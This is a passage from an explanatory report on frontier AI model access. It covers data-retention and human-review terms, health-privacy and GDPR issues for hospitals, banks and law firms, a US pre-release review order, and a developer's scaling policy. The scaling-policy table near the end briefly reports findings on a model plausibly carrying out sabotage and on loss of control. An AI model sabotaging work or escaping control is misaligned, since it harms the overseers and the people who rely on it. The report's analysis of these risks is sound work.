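| Fable 5 pinned to Stockholm, June 2026 only | Stockholm | Disputed: AWS wrote that data would leave its boundary, Anthropic that it stayed inside AWS | Anthropic's reviewers, country not specified |
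| Fable 5 on Google Cloud, EU endpoint, if available | The EU | Google's logs, location to be confirmed | Google staff after a flag, and Anthropic through the required sharing |

The lawyers had the Stockholm row in mind, but even that route wouldn't have given them a European reviewer. If AWS restored it under today's terms, processing and storage would both be in Sweden, and only the reviewer's location would be unsettled.

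The firm could also use a model that isn't designated. Opus 5.5 has an EU profile on Bedrock, and AWS doesn't require human review for it. Goel reports that Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most coding and office work, so the firm may lose little by using Fable only for tasks that contain nothing sensitive.

If the firm is eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, no copy is stored for a time. In its abuse-detection documentation for Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS promised eligible customers zero data retention until 31 December 2026, though Anthropic's terms for the exception don't give that date. Once AWS supports customer-owned storage, the firm could keep its records in Frankfurt, but the model would still process each request in whichever Region the Global profile routed it to.

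## Can hospitals, banks and law firms use a covered model?

Hospitals, banks and law firms hold other people's confidential information and have legal duties about who may see it. They need a legal ground for letting an outside company keep a copy that its staff may read, however good the company's security is. A retailer that lets Anthropic store its prompts for 30 days mostly risks its own information.

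It is fairly clear that American hospitals can use a covered model, because US health-privacy law lets a vendor keep patient data under the right contract. The position under European data-protection law is unsettled. For banks and law firms, the answer depends largely on who reads the stored text.

### Patient data and Anthropic's agreement

HIPAA, the main American health privacy law, covers hospitals, clinics and health insurers. Before one of them lets a vendor handle patients' identifiable health information, the two must sign a business associate agreement (BAA), which limits what the vendor may do with the information and requires the vendor to protect it. HIPAA doesn't forbid the vendor from storing the information, so the hospital has to check whether its BAA covers the Claude product and settings it wants to use.

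In 2024, Anthropic offered a BAA only for its developer interface, and only to customers who qualified for zero retention. Under that policy, no hospital could have used a Covered Model with patient data on the standard terms. Anthropic now has "HIPAA-ready" set-ups that store text in the usual way. In late October 2026, Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)* listed these combinations (Cowork is the company's agent for office tasks):

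| Product and set-up | Retention | Does the BAA apply? | Covered Models available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat on a HIPAA-ready Enterprise plan | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| HIPAA-ready organisation on the developer platform | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Code or Cowork on an Enterprise plan, with the HIPAA configuration | Standard | Yes | Yes |
| Developer platform or Claude Code with ZDR | None | Yes | No, unless Anthropic makes an exception |
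| Claude Code or Cowork on an Enterprise plan, without the HIPAA configuration | Standard | No | Yes |
| Regular developer platform | Standard | No | Yes |
| Claude Code through Google Cloud | Standard | No | Yes |

The last three rows are the risky ones because an employee could paste a patient's notes into Fable 5.2 there and get a useful answer, even though Anthropic's BAA wouldn't cover the exchange. Anthropic tells customers not to do this, but doesn't describe any software that would prevent it.

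Guides from the summer may be wrong about whether a BAA can cover the use of Covered Models in Claude Code and Cowork. IntuitionLabs' *Is Claude HIPAA Compliant?* (2026), for example, quotes an earlier statement by Anthropic that no configuration gave BAA-covered access to these models in either product. According to Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreements (BAA) for Commercial Customers*, an Enterprise plan has no BAA until its Primary Owner, the top administrator, activates HIPAA compliance and accepts the agreement.

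A single organisation on the developer platform can't be both HIPAA-ready and under ZDR. A hospital that wants Fable for patient records and ZDR for its programmers' use of Claude Code needs two organisations, and has to send patient data only to services its BAA covers.

Anthropic's business associate agreement doesn't cover services bought through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so a hospital that uses Claude there has to ask the cloud company about coverage. If the hospital uses Claude inside another firm's software, coverage depends on that firm's terms. *Extended AI Features* (2026), a help page from Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, listed Fable 5 as not HIPAA-compliant at launch, so a hospital's lawyers would have had to keep patient records out of the model.

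Anthropic's list of set-ups doesn't explain what its reviewers may do with a flagged patient record. HIPAA allows a business associate agreement (BAA) to let the vendor make some use of the data for its own administration, and a hospital should check that its agreement permits safety review. According to a 2024 copy of Anthropic's *Business Associate Agreement*, the BAA takes priority over the company's general terms, so a limit in the BAA would override a looser one in those terms.

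### OpenAI's healthcare terms

OpenAI calls its version of the contract a Business Associate and Healthcare Addendum. If OpenAI withdraws ZDR for a model and moves the customer to one of its two fallback settings, it still lets the customer send patient data to eligible interfaces, though it may then keep that data. Under Safety Retention, an OpenAI reviewer could read a patient's record.

The fallbacks support fewer features than ZDR. OpenAI's real-time interface works with ZDR but with neither fallback, so a clinic that runs a telephone service on it might have to redesign the service after losing ZDR. The addendum does not cover live web search at all.

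### Purpose and duration under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable person. Suppose a German insurer asks Fable 5.2 to summarise a claimant's letter to help settle the claim. Once the insurer has the summary, it needs no extra copy of the letter. The 30-day copy is kept for a different purpose, to catch misuse.

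Under the GDPR's purpose limitation rule, an organisation can't use data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose it collected the data for. The insurer could plausibly argue that checking for stolen credentials is compatible, since it protects the claimant's data too. It would have more trouble making that argument about helping an American company look for people developing weapons.

A second rule, storage limitation, allows an organisation to keep personal data only for as long as the purpose requires. It sets no fixed number of days, so 30 may be acceptable, but someone has to be able to justify it. Help Net Security noted that Anthropic doesn't claim detection requires exactly 30 days. Anthropic may keep flagged text for up to two years, which would need a stronger reason, especially if the flag was a false alarm.

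The GDPR does not generally ban storing data, and its requirements do not depend on whether the data are proprietary. CX Today therefore overstated the law when it reported that storing proprietary data violates GDPR requirements.

### When the provider counts as a controller

Under the GDPR, the controller decides why and how to process personal data and must justify the processing. A processor handles data on the controller's behalf. According to Heuking's *Anthropic Claude in the Enterprise* (2026), a German law firm's guide published four days before Fable 5, the commercial customer is typically the controller and Anthropic is the processor. Anthropic has also written that it processes data only as the customer instructs.

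The retention rule doesn't fit that description well. Anthropic decided to keep the copy, for how long, and which of its staff may read it. Customers who instruct Anthropic to delete the copy immediately can't use the model unless they qualify for the temporary exception.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, published draft guidelines on these roles in 2020. Under the draft, only controllers may decide the "essential means" of processing, including how long to keep data and who has access (Mayer Brown, 2020). Processors may choose practical details such as hardware and security measures. The board kept this distinction in the final 2021 version.

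Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020* adds that a company can be a processor for some operations and a controller for others, and that the facts can override the label in a contract. Anthropic could therefore be a processor when Claude summarises the letter and a controller when Anthropic stores the letter and scans it for misuse. Anthropic's *Data Processing Addendum* defines both terms by reference to the applicable law.

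A reasonable counterargument is that a processor may offer a standard service if the customer approves how it works, and customers do accept retention before they use Fable. The industry association DIGITALEUROPE (2020) told the board that retention periods are often off-the-shelf parts of a processor's service and needn't make the provider a controller. This is convincing for something like routine backups, which the customer wants, but less so for safety retention, because Anthropic is partly pursuing its own purpose. Looking for stolen credentials helps the customer, but looking for customers who are building weapons protects other people from those customers.

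No data-protection authority appears to have ruled on an AI company's mandatory retention of data for safety purposes. Going by the board's guidelines, Anthropic is more likely than not a controller for at least part of the monitoring.

If Anthropic is a controller of the data it keeps, it would need its own legal basis, probably its legitimate interests, and would generally have to inform the people whose data it keeps. The insurer would also need a legal basis for disclosing the letter to another controller. Health details are the hardest case, since the GDPR requires a specific exception for them and a company's legitimate interests don't count as one. If Anthropic is only a processor, the insurer itself has to justify the 30-day retention, for a purpose it didn't choose.

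Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) should make the insurer's position easier, because the insurer holds the records and its own staff read them. But Mayer Brown notes that a party can be a controller without having access to the data. Anthropic still requires 30 days of storage under EFS and decides what the software looks for.

### Transfers to the United States

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside Europe, which matters for the Munich firm whose Fable prompts could be sent to Ohio. Transfers to the US are lawful with the right safeguards. Heuking reports that Anthropic isn't certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which lets certified American companies receive European data. Anthropic relies instead on standard contractual clauses, contract terms approved by the European Commission. AWS is certified, which may give a Bedrock customer a simpler legal basis for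 the transfer to the US. The Global profile can also send text to other countries, and transfers to each of them would need their own legal basis.

In early June, Heuking advised choosing a version of Claude run by AWS or Google in an EU region, and excluding or controlling global routing. That option is no longer available for the Fable models on Bedrock. The firm also warns that US authorities may be able to demand data from American companies even when the servers are abroad. Retention increases the amount of data they could demand.

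### Banks and outside reviewers

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic for months on what became EFS. In a testimonial that Anthropic published with its announcement, the center's chief executive, Scott DePasquale, said the eight had defined who holds the data and the keys, what automated review can access, and when a person may look.

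Banks already monitor their own staff for misconduct, so they were used to the idea. According to Anthropic, many regulated customers wanted their own employees to do any human review of flagged conversations. Strict rules govern who may see non-public information, privileged legal material and drug-safety reports, and these customers already have staff with the training and clearance to read them. If a bank used Claude to prepare a merger, an outside reviewer who opened the conversation could learn about the deal before it was public.

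Approving another data vendor is slow for any bank. European banks must also comply with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025 and requires their contracts with technology suppliers to name the regions or countries where the suppliers process and store data. A bank would struggle to name those locations for a service that may send each request to a different part of the world.

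### Client work and legal privilege

Harvey made Fable 5 an opt-in feature on launch day. Harvey (2026) told customers that Anthropic's retention and possible review differed from the commitments in their existing agreements, so each firm's administrators had to decide whether to turn it on. Legal IT Insider's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 launch* predicted "a giant no on client work". Harvey also noted on its help page that Anthropic labels flagged text as a true or false alarm and may use those labels to improve its safety systems. This partly answers whether "no training" covers classifiers as well as Claude.

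Lawyers worry about privilege, the rule that keeps an opponent from obtaining confidential communications between lawyer and client. *Privileged by Design*, by jdblecher, describes a February 2026 ruling by a federal judge in New York that a defendant's conversations with Claude weren't privileged. One of the three grounds involved the operator's published policies. The other two were that Claude isn't a lawyer and that the defendant wasn't seeking legal advice from it.

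The ruling doesn't decide what happens when a law firm uses Claude under a commercial contract with confidentiality terms. Firms already store privileged files with email and document companies, which doesn't normally destroy the privilege. Still, an opponent could cite a published policy that lets a provider's staff read some conversations, so a cautious firm would get the client's consent first.

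According to Legaltech Hub's *When Zero Data Retention Stops Being Zero*, some kinds of legal work will probably trigger more reviews than others. A firm defending an accused hacker, for example, may have to paste in the code at issue, and a classifier might well flag it. Some of a firm's most sensitive files could therefore be the most likely to reach a reviewer.

### Did companies ban Fable 5?

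Microsoft is the best-documented case, but the evidence comes from a single report in The Verge, based on unnamed sources. According to that report, which Reuters relayed on 10 June 2026, Microsoft was limiting employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the retention terms. The concern was about customer data and confidential information. TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*, which also relied on The Verge, described the ban as temporary.

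At the time, Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub was offering the same model, Fable 5, to customers through its Copilot coding assistant. It had added the model on 9 June, with a notice that the model required data retention (GitHub, 2026). GitHub suspended access for everyone on 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew the model, which made the reported restriction moot within days. Microsoft doesn't appear to have said publicly what its lawyers decided, or whether the restriction resumed when the model returned in July.

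Not all reported bans are about data retention. JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs removed Claude for staff in Hong Kong. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic faces more scrutiny ahead of IPO*, citing the Financial Times, attributes JPMorgan's decision to the wording of Anthropic's usage terms, which affected Claude models generally.

### What the alternatives cost

The simplest option is to keep ZDR and use a model that isn't designated. That model will do worse on hard tasks, but the gap may be smaller than advertised. On Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark, which counts a task only if the model gets every part right, Fable 5 scored 13.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 10.4%. At those rates, a firm that stayed with Opus in June would have completed about 29 fewer tasks in every 1,000, and either model would have failed most of the tasks. The newer Opus 5.5 isn't designated either. ZDR also has gaps that the customer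 has to watch for. Anthropic warns, for instance, that files uploaded through its files interface stay there until the customer deletes them.

A customer can instead open a separate workspace with retention and use it only for non-sensitive work. This costs little, but staff have to sort every task correctly, because even one client letter pasted into the workspace would be retained. The work that would benefit most from a better model, such as a complicated lawsuit or diagnosis, is often too sensitive to include.

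Customer-held storage under EFS should cost little. If a bank makes 10,000 requests a day and each record is 100 kilobytes, it holds about 30 gigabytes at any time, which costs roughly a dollar a month at ordinary cloud prices. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that he expected the fees to be "immaterial". Staff cost far more, because monitoring alerts for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time people once holidays are included. A small clinic is unlikely to have the staff for this, and it may not be eligible for EFS.

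The last option is to switch to another provider. Metz quotes a company report in which Anthropic warned that the retention policy could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. OpenAI still offers ZDR on its most advanced models to customers it approves. A bank that moves has to put OpenAI through the same vendor checks, rewrite and retest its software, and negotiate over OpenAI's right to withdraw ZDR from a model later. It should also buy from OpenAI directly or through Bedrock, because Google Cloud keeps every prompt to OpenAI's flagship models by default.

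## What does the US federal review of covered frontier models involve?

Every step of the federal review under Executive Order 14409 is voluntary, and the review takes place before any hospital, bank or law firm can buy the model. A developer may ask the government whether an unreleased model counts as a covered frontier model, give officials access to it for up to 30 days, and work with them to choose its first outside users. The order doesn't require anyone to keep user data or run inference in a particular place.

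The government has gone further than the text. In June 2026, before the scheme had detailed rules, officials asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6 and approved its early customers one by one. The White House finished the rules in August but hasn't published them.

### The steps in the order

The full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Besides building the classified benchmark, the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber defence agency) had to design a voluntary framework with developers under section 3. Through the framework, a developer can:

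1. approach the government about a model still in development, to find out whether it is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
3. work with the government to select the trusted partners that get early access.

The 30-day limit on government access counts back from the release to partners, not the public release, and the order sets no length for the partner stage. If a developer plans to give a model to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April, government access could begin on 30 January, 61 days before the public launch, without exceeding the limit. An earlier draft allowed 90 days for government access alone, according to Tom's Hardware.

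The partner stage is meant to give defenders, such as the firms that run power grids and payment systems, time to find and repair security flaws in widely used software before attackers get the same model. Section 2 of the order tells CISA to help smaller operators, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A rural hospital could therefore be an early user, though it would use the model to check its own network, not to summarise patients' notes.

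Developers need to protect their secrets during the review, above all the model's weights, which are the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer. The order makes government access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. It doesn't define any of these, and Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* notes that the safeguards for weights and trade secrets depend on how officials implement the order. The order also doesn't specify whether officials get a copy of the weights or only send questions to a model on the developer's own machines. The second option would be much safer for the developer.

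The order also doesn't say how a review ends. It has no pass or fail and no procedure for a developer who disagrees with the officials. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a maximum review period, after which the developer could release the model by default. Officials who wanted to restrict it for longer would have to name the law that lets them do so. She also wants officials to give written reasons and developers to be able to appeal to another government authority.

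The clause on licensing, section 3(c), limits only what "this section" authorises. It doesn't forbid officials from restricting a model under another law, and section 5 leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact. Under section 5, the order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer couldn't sue based on the licensing clause alone.

### The earlier testing agreements

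The government was already testing models when Trump signed the order. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests them under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026, the department announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined earlier, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

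The order doesn't mention CAISI or cancel its agreements, so a developer can have a model tested under both arrangements. But it puts the NSA's director in charge of designation and requires only consultation with the Commerce Department, through the director of CAISI's parent institute. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect.

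CAISI is also short of money and leadership. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to a November Associated Press story that América TeVé carried in Spanish as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*. CAISI hired a director in April and dismissed them within days, and the replacement resigned after a few months. The unit is now called CAISSI, with "superintelligence" in its name, and two former officials told the Associated Press that it had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear the White House will soften or suppress its findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring the unit more money.

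### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June 2026. It had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, including in meetings between its chief executive, Sam Altman, and the White House. Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked for a limited launch. Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

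OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June with around 20 partners. It had expected it might have to stagger the release but hadn't anticipated restrictions this severe, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Stratfor noted that on the same day the Commerce Department cleared Anthropic to release Claude Mythos 5 to a small set of government-approved organisations, after the June export-control directive had taken that model offline.

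OpenAI publicly objected, writing that it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process keeps the best tools from people who need them. The company's list of those people, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, includes cyber defenders, whom the order's partner stage is supposed to help.

Fortune (2026) reported that Altman later described a "collaborative back and forth" with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the administration gave the broad launch a "green light" on 7 July, and OpenAI released the model to the public two days later.

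| Step | The order's text | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Who leads for the government | The NSA's director decides whether a model is covered | Two White House offices made the request, and two cabinet secretaries joined the talks |
| Government's turn | Up to 30 days of access before partners | About a month of previews before partners |
| Choice of partners | Developer and government together | Government approved each of about 20 customers |
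| Partner stage | No set length | 13 days |
| Public release | No permission needed | OpenAI waited for a green light |

The sequence resembles the one in the order, but the government had more control at the last three steps than the order provides for. The framework didn't exist yet, so the case shows what officials were prepared to ask for without written rules, but not how they behave when they have rules to follow.

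The request delayed OpenAI's planned launch by 13 days. Stratfor warned that such federal limits could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals. One 13-day delay probably wouldn't have that effect, but delays at every release would be more serious for a company that launches several models a year.

### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the final version with companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present, and *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*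 (Forlini, 2026) adds Microsoft.

Even these companies may not have a copy of the document. Officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies are largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (9 September 2026).

What the public knows comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. The fullest account is Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August. In that account:

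- a covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, with no clear definition of either phrase;
- the framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download;
- a model under review stays in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who gets access to it;
- officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review;
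- companies should submit models that are close to release, not early versions.

This definition doesn't quite match the order's cyber test, since "national security risks" could also include help with biological weapons. The NSA's classified threshold may still be the actual test, and the looser phrase only a summary of it. One person told Axios in September that the definition amounts to the government telling companies that they know when they're making a new frontier model.

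The exclusion of open models isn't in the order either, and it's hard to justify on security grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model after release but can't recall open weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Nolan points out that the exclusion also covers the Chinese open models that worry Washington most. On 5 August The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models, but no announcement appears to have followed.

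Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the 30 days. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would restrict companies' internal use of an unreleased model. It could also mean federal employees. That reading fits the order better, because the order's insider-risk requirements apply to the government's access, and a developer would demand secure storage and access logs before handing over its weights. Only someone who has read the framework could confirm which reading is right.

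Testing a nearly finished model shows officials something close to what the public will get, but if they find a serious problem in the last few weeks before the planned launch, the developer has little time to fix it.

The framework wasn't public on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. That month, a White House official told Axios that work with industry on implementation was continuing. The framework still wasn't public on 13 October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders didn't know which models it covers or whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. As of early December, there appears to be no report of its release.

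### User data and inference location

The order does not require developers or cloud companies to retain customers' prompts or to run a model in a particular country. A company that keeps Fable prompts for 30 days is following Anthropic's terms or its cloud provider's, not federal law.

The known parts of the framework don't cover customer data. The access logs record who uses the model during the review, and the high-security environment is for the model. The framework may have a hidden clause on customer data, but because it is voluntary, it couldn't impose a duty on a customer who had never agreed to it.

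However, the government may learn who a model's first customers are. OpenAI told the government which partners were in its GPT-5.6 preview. It didn't mention sharing anything those partners typed. A company that joins such a preview should assume that officials know it is taking part, and ask the developer what else the government receives.

### Is the review voluntary?

Critics on the left and right say the scheme is effectively a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on the day of the GPT-5.6 preview, argued that the order had created an involuntary preapproval regime. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan much the same. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the longest case, conceding that no single step created a licensing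 regime but arguing that the steps together amount to one.

Defenders can point to section 3(c) and to OpenAI's description of its own staged release as voluntary, according to Fortune (2026). De Mooy, a critic of the scheme, agrees that the order gives the government no power to make companies hand over their models.

The defenders are right about the order's text, because a developer that ignores the order breaks no rule in it and faces no penalty under it. The Center for American Progress goes too far when it calls the June action against Anthropic a stark contradiction of the order, because the Commerce Department used export-control powers that the order did not change. But those powers also weaken the defence, because a clause that limits only section 3 gives a developer little protection if officials can stop a release under a different law.

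The critics have the stronger argument about June and July. A licensing system requires companies to get permission before they act and gives them reason to fear acting without it. Both Anthropic and OpenAI waited for permission that summer, Anthropic under a legal directive and OpenAI at the government's request. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had reason to fear doing so because a rival's best models had gone offline two weeks earlier.

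It's less certain that fear explains OpenAI's cooperation. *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said the company had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic's models went offline. OpenAI seems to have started cooperating willingly and then faced tougher terms than it expected. Nobody outside the talks knows what officials would have done if OpenAI had launched anyway.

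The evidence above doesn't show how the scheme has worked since August, because the critics quoted here wrote between June and August and the administration doesn't appear to publish a list of the models it has reviewed. If a major developer released a highly capable model without a review and faced no consequences, that would be good evidence that participation is voluntary, while a second forced withdrawal would be good evidence against that.

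Companies may also take part because it benefits them. De Mooy expects that a company could advertise that its model had completed the 30-day review, which might reassure a bank's procurement team. Just Security says more broadly that voluntary rules under the second Trump administration tend to give power to both the White House and the companies that sign up. A small developer could then feel pressure from customers to get a review that no law requires.

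### Does secrecy favour large firms?

The large firms have better information about the framework than other companies. Three of them commented on the draft, and a somewhat larger group heard the final version, while the companies that weren't invited have had to rely on press reports. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview and that a coalition from the left and right wants the framework published. The White House told Axios in August that it was talking to "many more" companies than the three, but didn't name them.

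It is harder to say whether this is a commercial advantage. A firm that knows the rules can plan its launch around them, and its customers may prefer a model that the government has tested. But the large firms also bear the burden of review. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to fall outside the framework, and a developer of open models that avoids a month of review could reach the market sooner. The secrecy probably does the most harm to a company just below the frontier, which can't tell whether its next model will be covered and has no contact at the White House to ask.

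The choice of trusted partners may matter more than the choice of developers. De Mooy counted roughly 100 organisations with access in early August and found no published criteria for choosing them. Early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable to any security company. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving one party's national committee early access before an election and denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would have trouble finding out because the list of partners is unpublished and there are no stated criteria.

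Developers might train models to pass a published test, which justifies keeping the tests secret, but not the procedure. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. A White House official defended the decision not to publish it, telling Axios that officials don't have to broadcast a document just because it's unclassified. De Mooy cites a precedent from export control, where the government published the encryption key lengths and hardware performance figures that triggered its rules but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could likewise publish the length of a review, the criteria for choosing partners and the ways to appeal without revealing test questions.

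### What the Accord and the pending bills would change

On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The Accord is also voluntary. Its single page commits the companies to monitor their models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, have an internal team check their controls, and bring in an outside auditor, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

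The published commitments cover more dangers than the June order and apply during both training and deployment, but the companies and the auditors they hire do the checking. The commitments don't give officials earlier access to a model or make a launch wait for an auditor's approval. Crowell & Moring sees them as a move away from the government scrutiny set up by the order. They could still influence pre-release testing indirectly. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) observes that voluntary commitments can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign.

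CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, after a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the signatories would form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. A board committee at each company should also meet by the end of January to review compliance. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report to the president at about the same time. Its charter includes standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, so it could recommend changes to the review.

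Ordinarily, only Congress could make the review mandatory, and several proposals would go partway. According to EY, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would require outside audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, and would override state laws on developing models. De Mooy adds that it includes security testing and uses the same compute threshold as the state laws. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would move oversight from the security agencies to a civilian-led framework. Its co-sponsor Lori Trahan told Nolan that oversight belongs "where it can be seen and questioned".

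The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, with mandatory disclosure and court review. It describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts at some of this. Such a law would give the government a clearer power than it had in June, but it would give developers a way to challenge the use of that power, which they don't have under the order.

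A mandatory system could reuse the NSA's benchmark. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the order rules out an "FDA for AI" while building the measuring tool such an agency would need. None of the bills appears to have become law, and any that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its term on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

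## What must developers do before release under their own frameworks and US state law?

Before releasing a highly capable model, a large American developer must publish an account of its safety tests. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires it to describe the results truthfully and follow the safety framework it has already published. The developer doesn't need anyone's permission to release the model. It chooses the tests, runs most of them itself and decides whether the results are good enough.

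### Does the Covered Model label require a review before release?

Anthropic's "Covered Model" label requires no review before release. The policies on the page listing these models deal with retention, review of stored data, security and access, and all concern people who already have the model. The page's opening line mentions "capability thresholds" but doesn't name any or refer to a test required before launch.

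Models without the label go through pre-release testing too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which isn't a Covered Model, reports evaluations under the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. (A system card is the long technical document that a developer publishes alongside a model.)

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) doesn't quite promise a review of every release either. Version 3.4, effective 8 July 2026, commits the company to a Risk Report on its deployed models every three to six months. A new model gets a separate published analysis only if it is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed publicly.

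A model can meet the Covered Model test without meeting this one, though the two are similar. Fable 5.2 is covered, but it might not need a separate RSP analysis if it is only a little better than Fable 5.1. In practice, Anthropic published cards for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on launch day, and California's law requires a report on each new frontier model anyway.

The retention rule may have originated in the RSP, though. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had completed one of its safety goals, an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. The Covered Model terms followed ten weeks later. The report might explain why Anthropic chose 30 days, but it is internal.

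Anthropic also uses "covered models", in lower case, in a proposal for federal legislation, to mean models that would undergo catastrophic-risk testing. When the phrase appears next to a testing duty, it probably comes from that proposal, not the customer terms.

### The four thresholds in Anthropic's policy

The RSP describes four levels of capability or use that call for stronger protection. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives findings on all four.

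| Threshold | What it would take to reach it | Finding in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons (CB-1) | The model significantly helps someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use one | Reached |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons (CB-2) | The model can stand in for the few world-class specialists that such a project needs | Not reached, "with some uncertainty" |
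| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely heavily on the model, and it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely | Risk of catastrophic harm low, up from very low |
| Automated research | The model could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost, or AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress | Not reached |

Reaching a threshold doesn't stop a release. At CB-1, Anthropic promises to maintain classifiers that block dangerous requests, controls on which trusted users may bypass them, and security for the model's weights. Earlier versions of the RSP committed the company to reducing its own risks to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

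Under its current policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when all its competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments and Anthropic has to catch up with them. "Highly capable" means past the automated-research threshold. Anthropic says its models are well below that threshold, so neither promise currently applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but does not commit to it.

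The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, approve each Risk Report and any release plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors. The board and the trust must approve a report only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already pose the same danger.

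Outsiders have a smaller role. Anthropic must get an external review of a Risk Report if the report both covers a highly capable model and has had important material redacted, or if the trust asks for a review. Otherwise, the company only aspires to get one. It commissions a check about once a year on whether it followed its own procedures, but the check doesn't cover whether its conclusions about risk were right.

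The table omits cyberattacks, even though hacking ability is a large part of the reason for Fable's restrictions. Anthropic covers them in a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with California's SB 53. The framework also covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. A reader who checks only the RSP would miss Anthropic's main framework for cyberattacks, the risk that most affects customers.

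### What the tests involve

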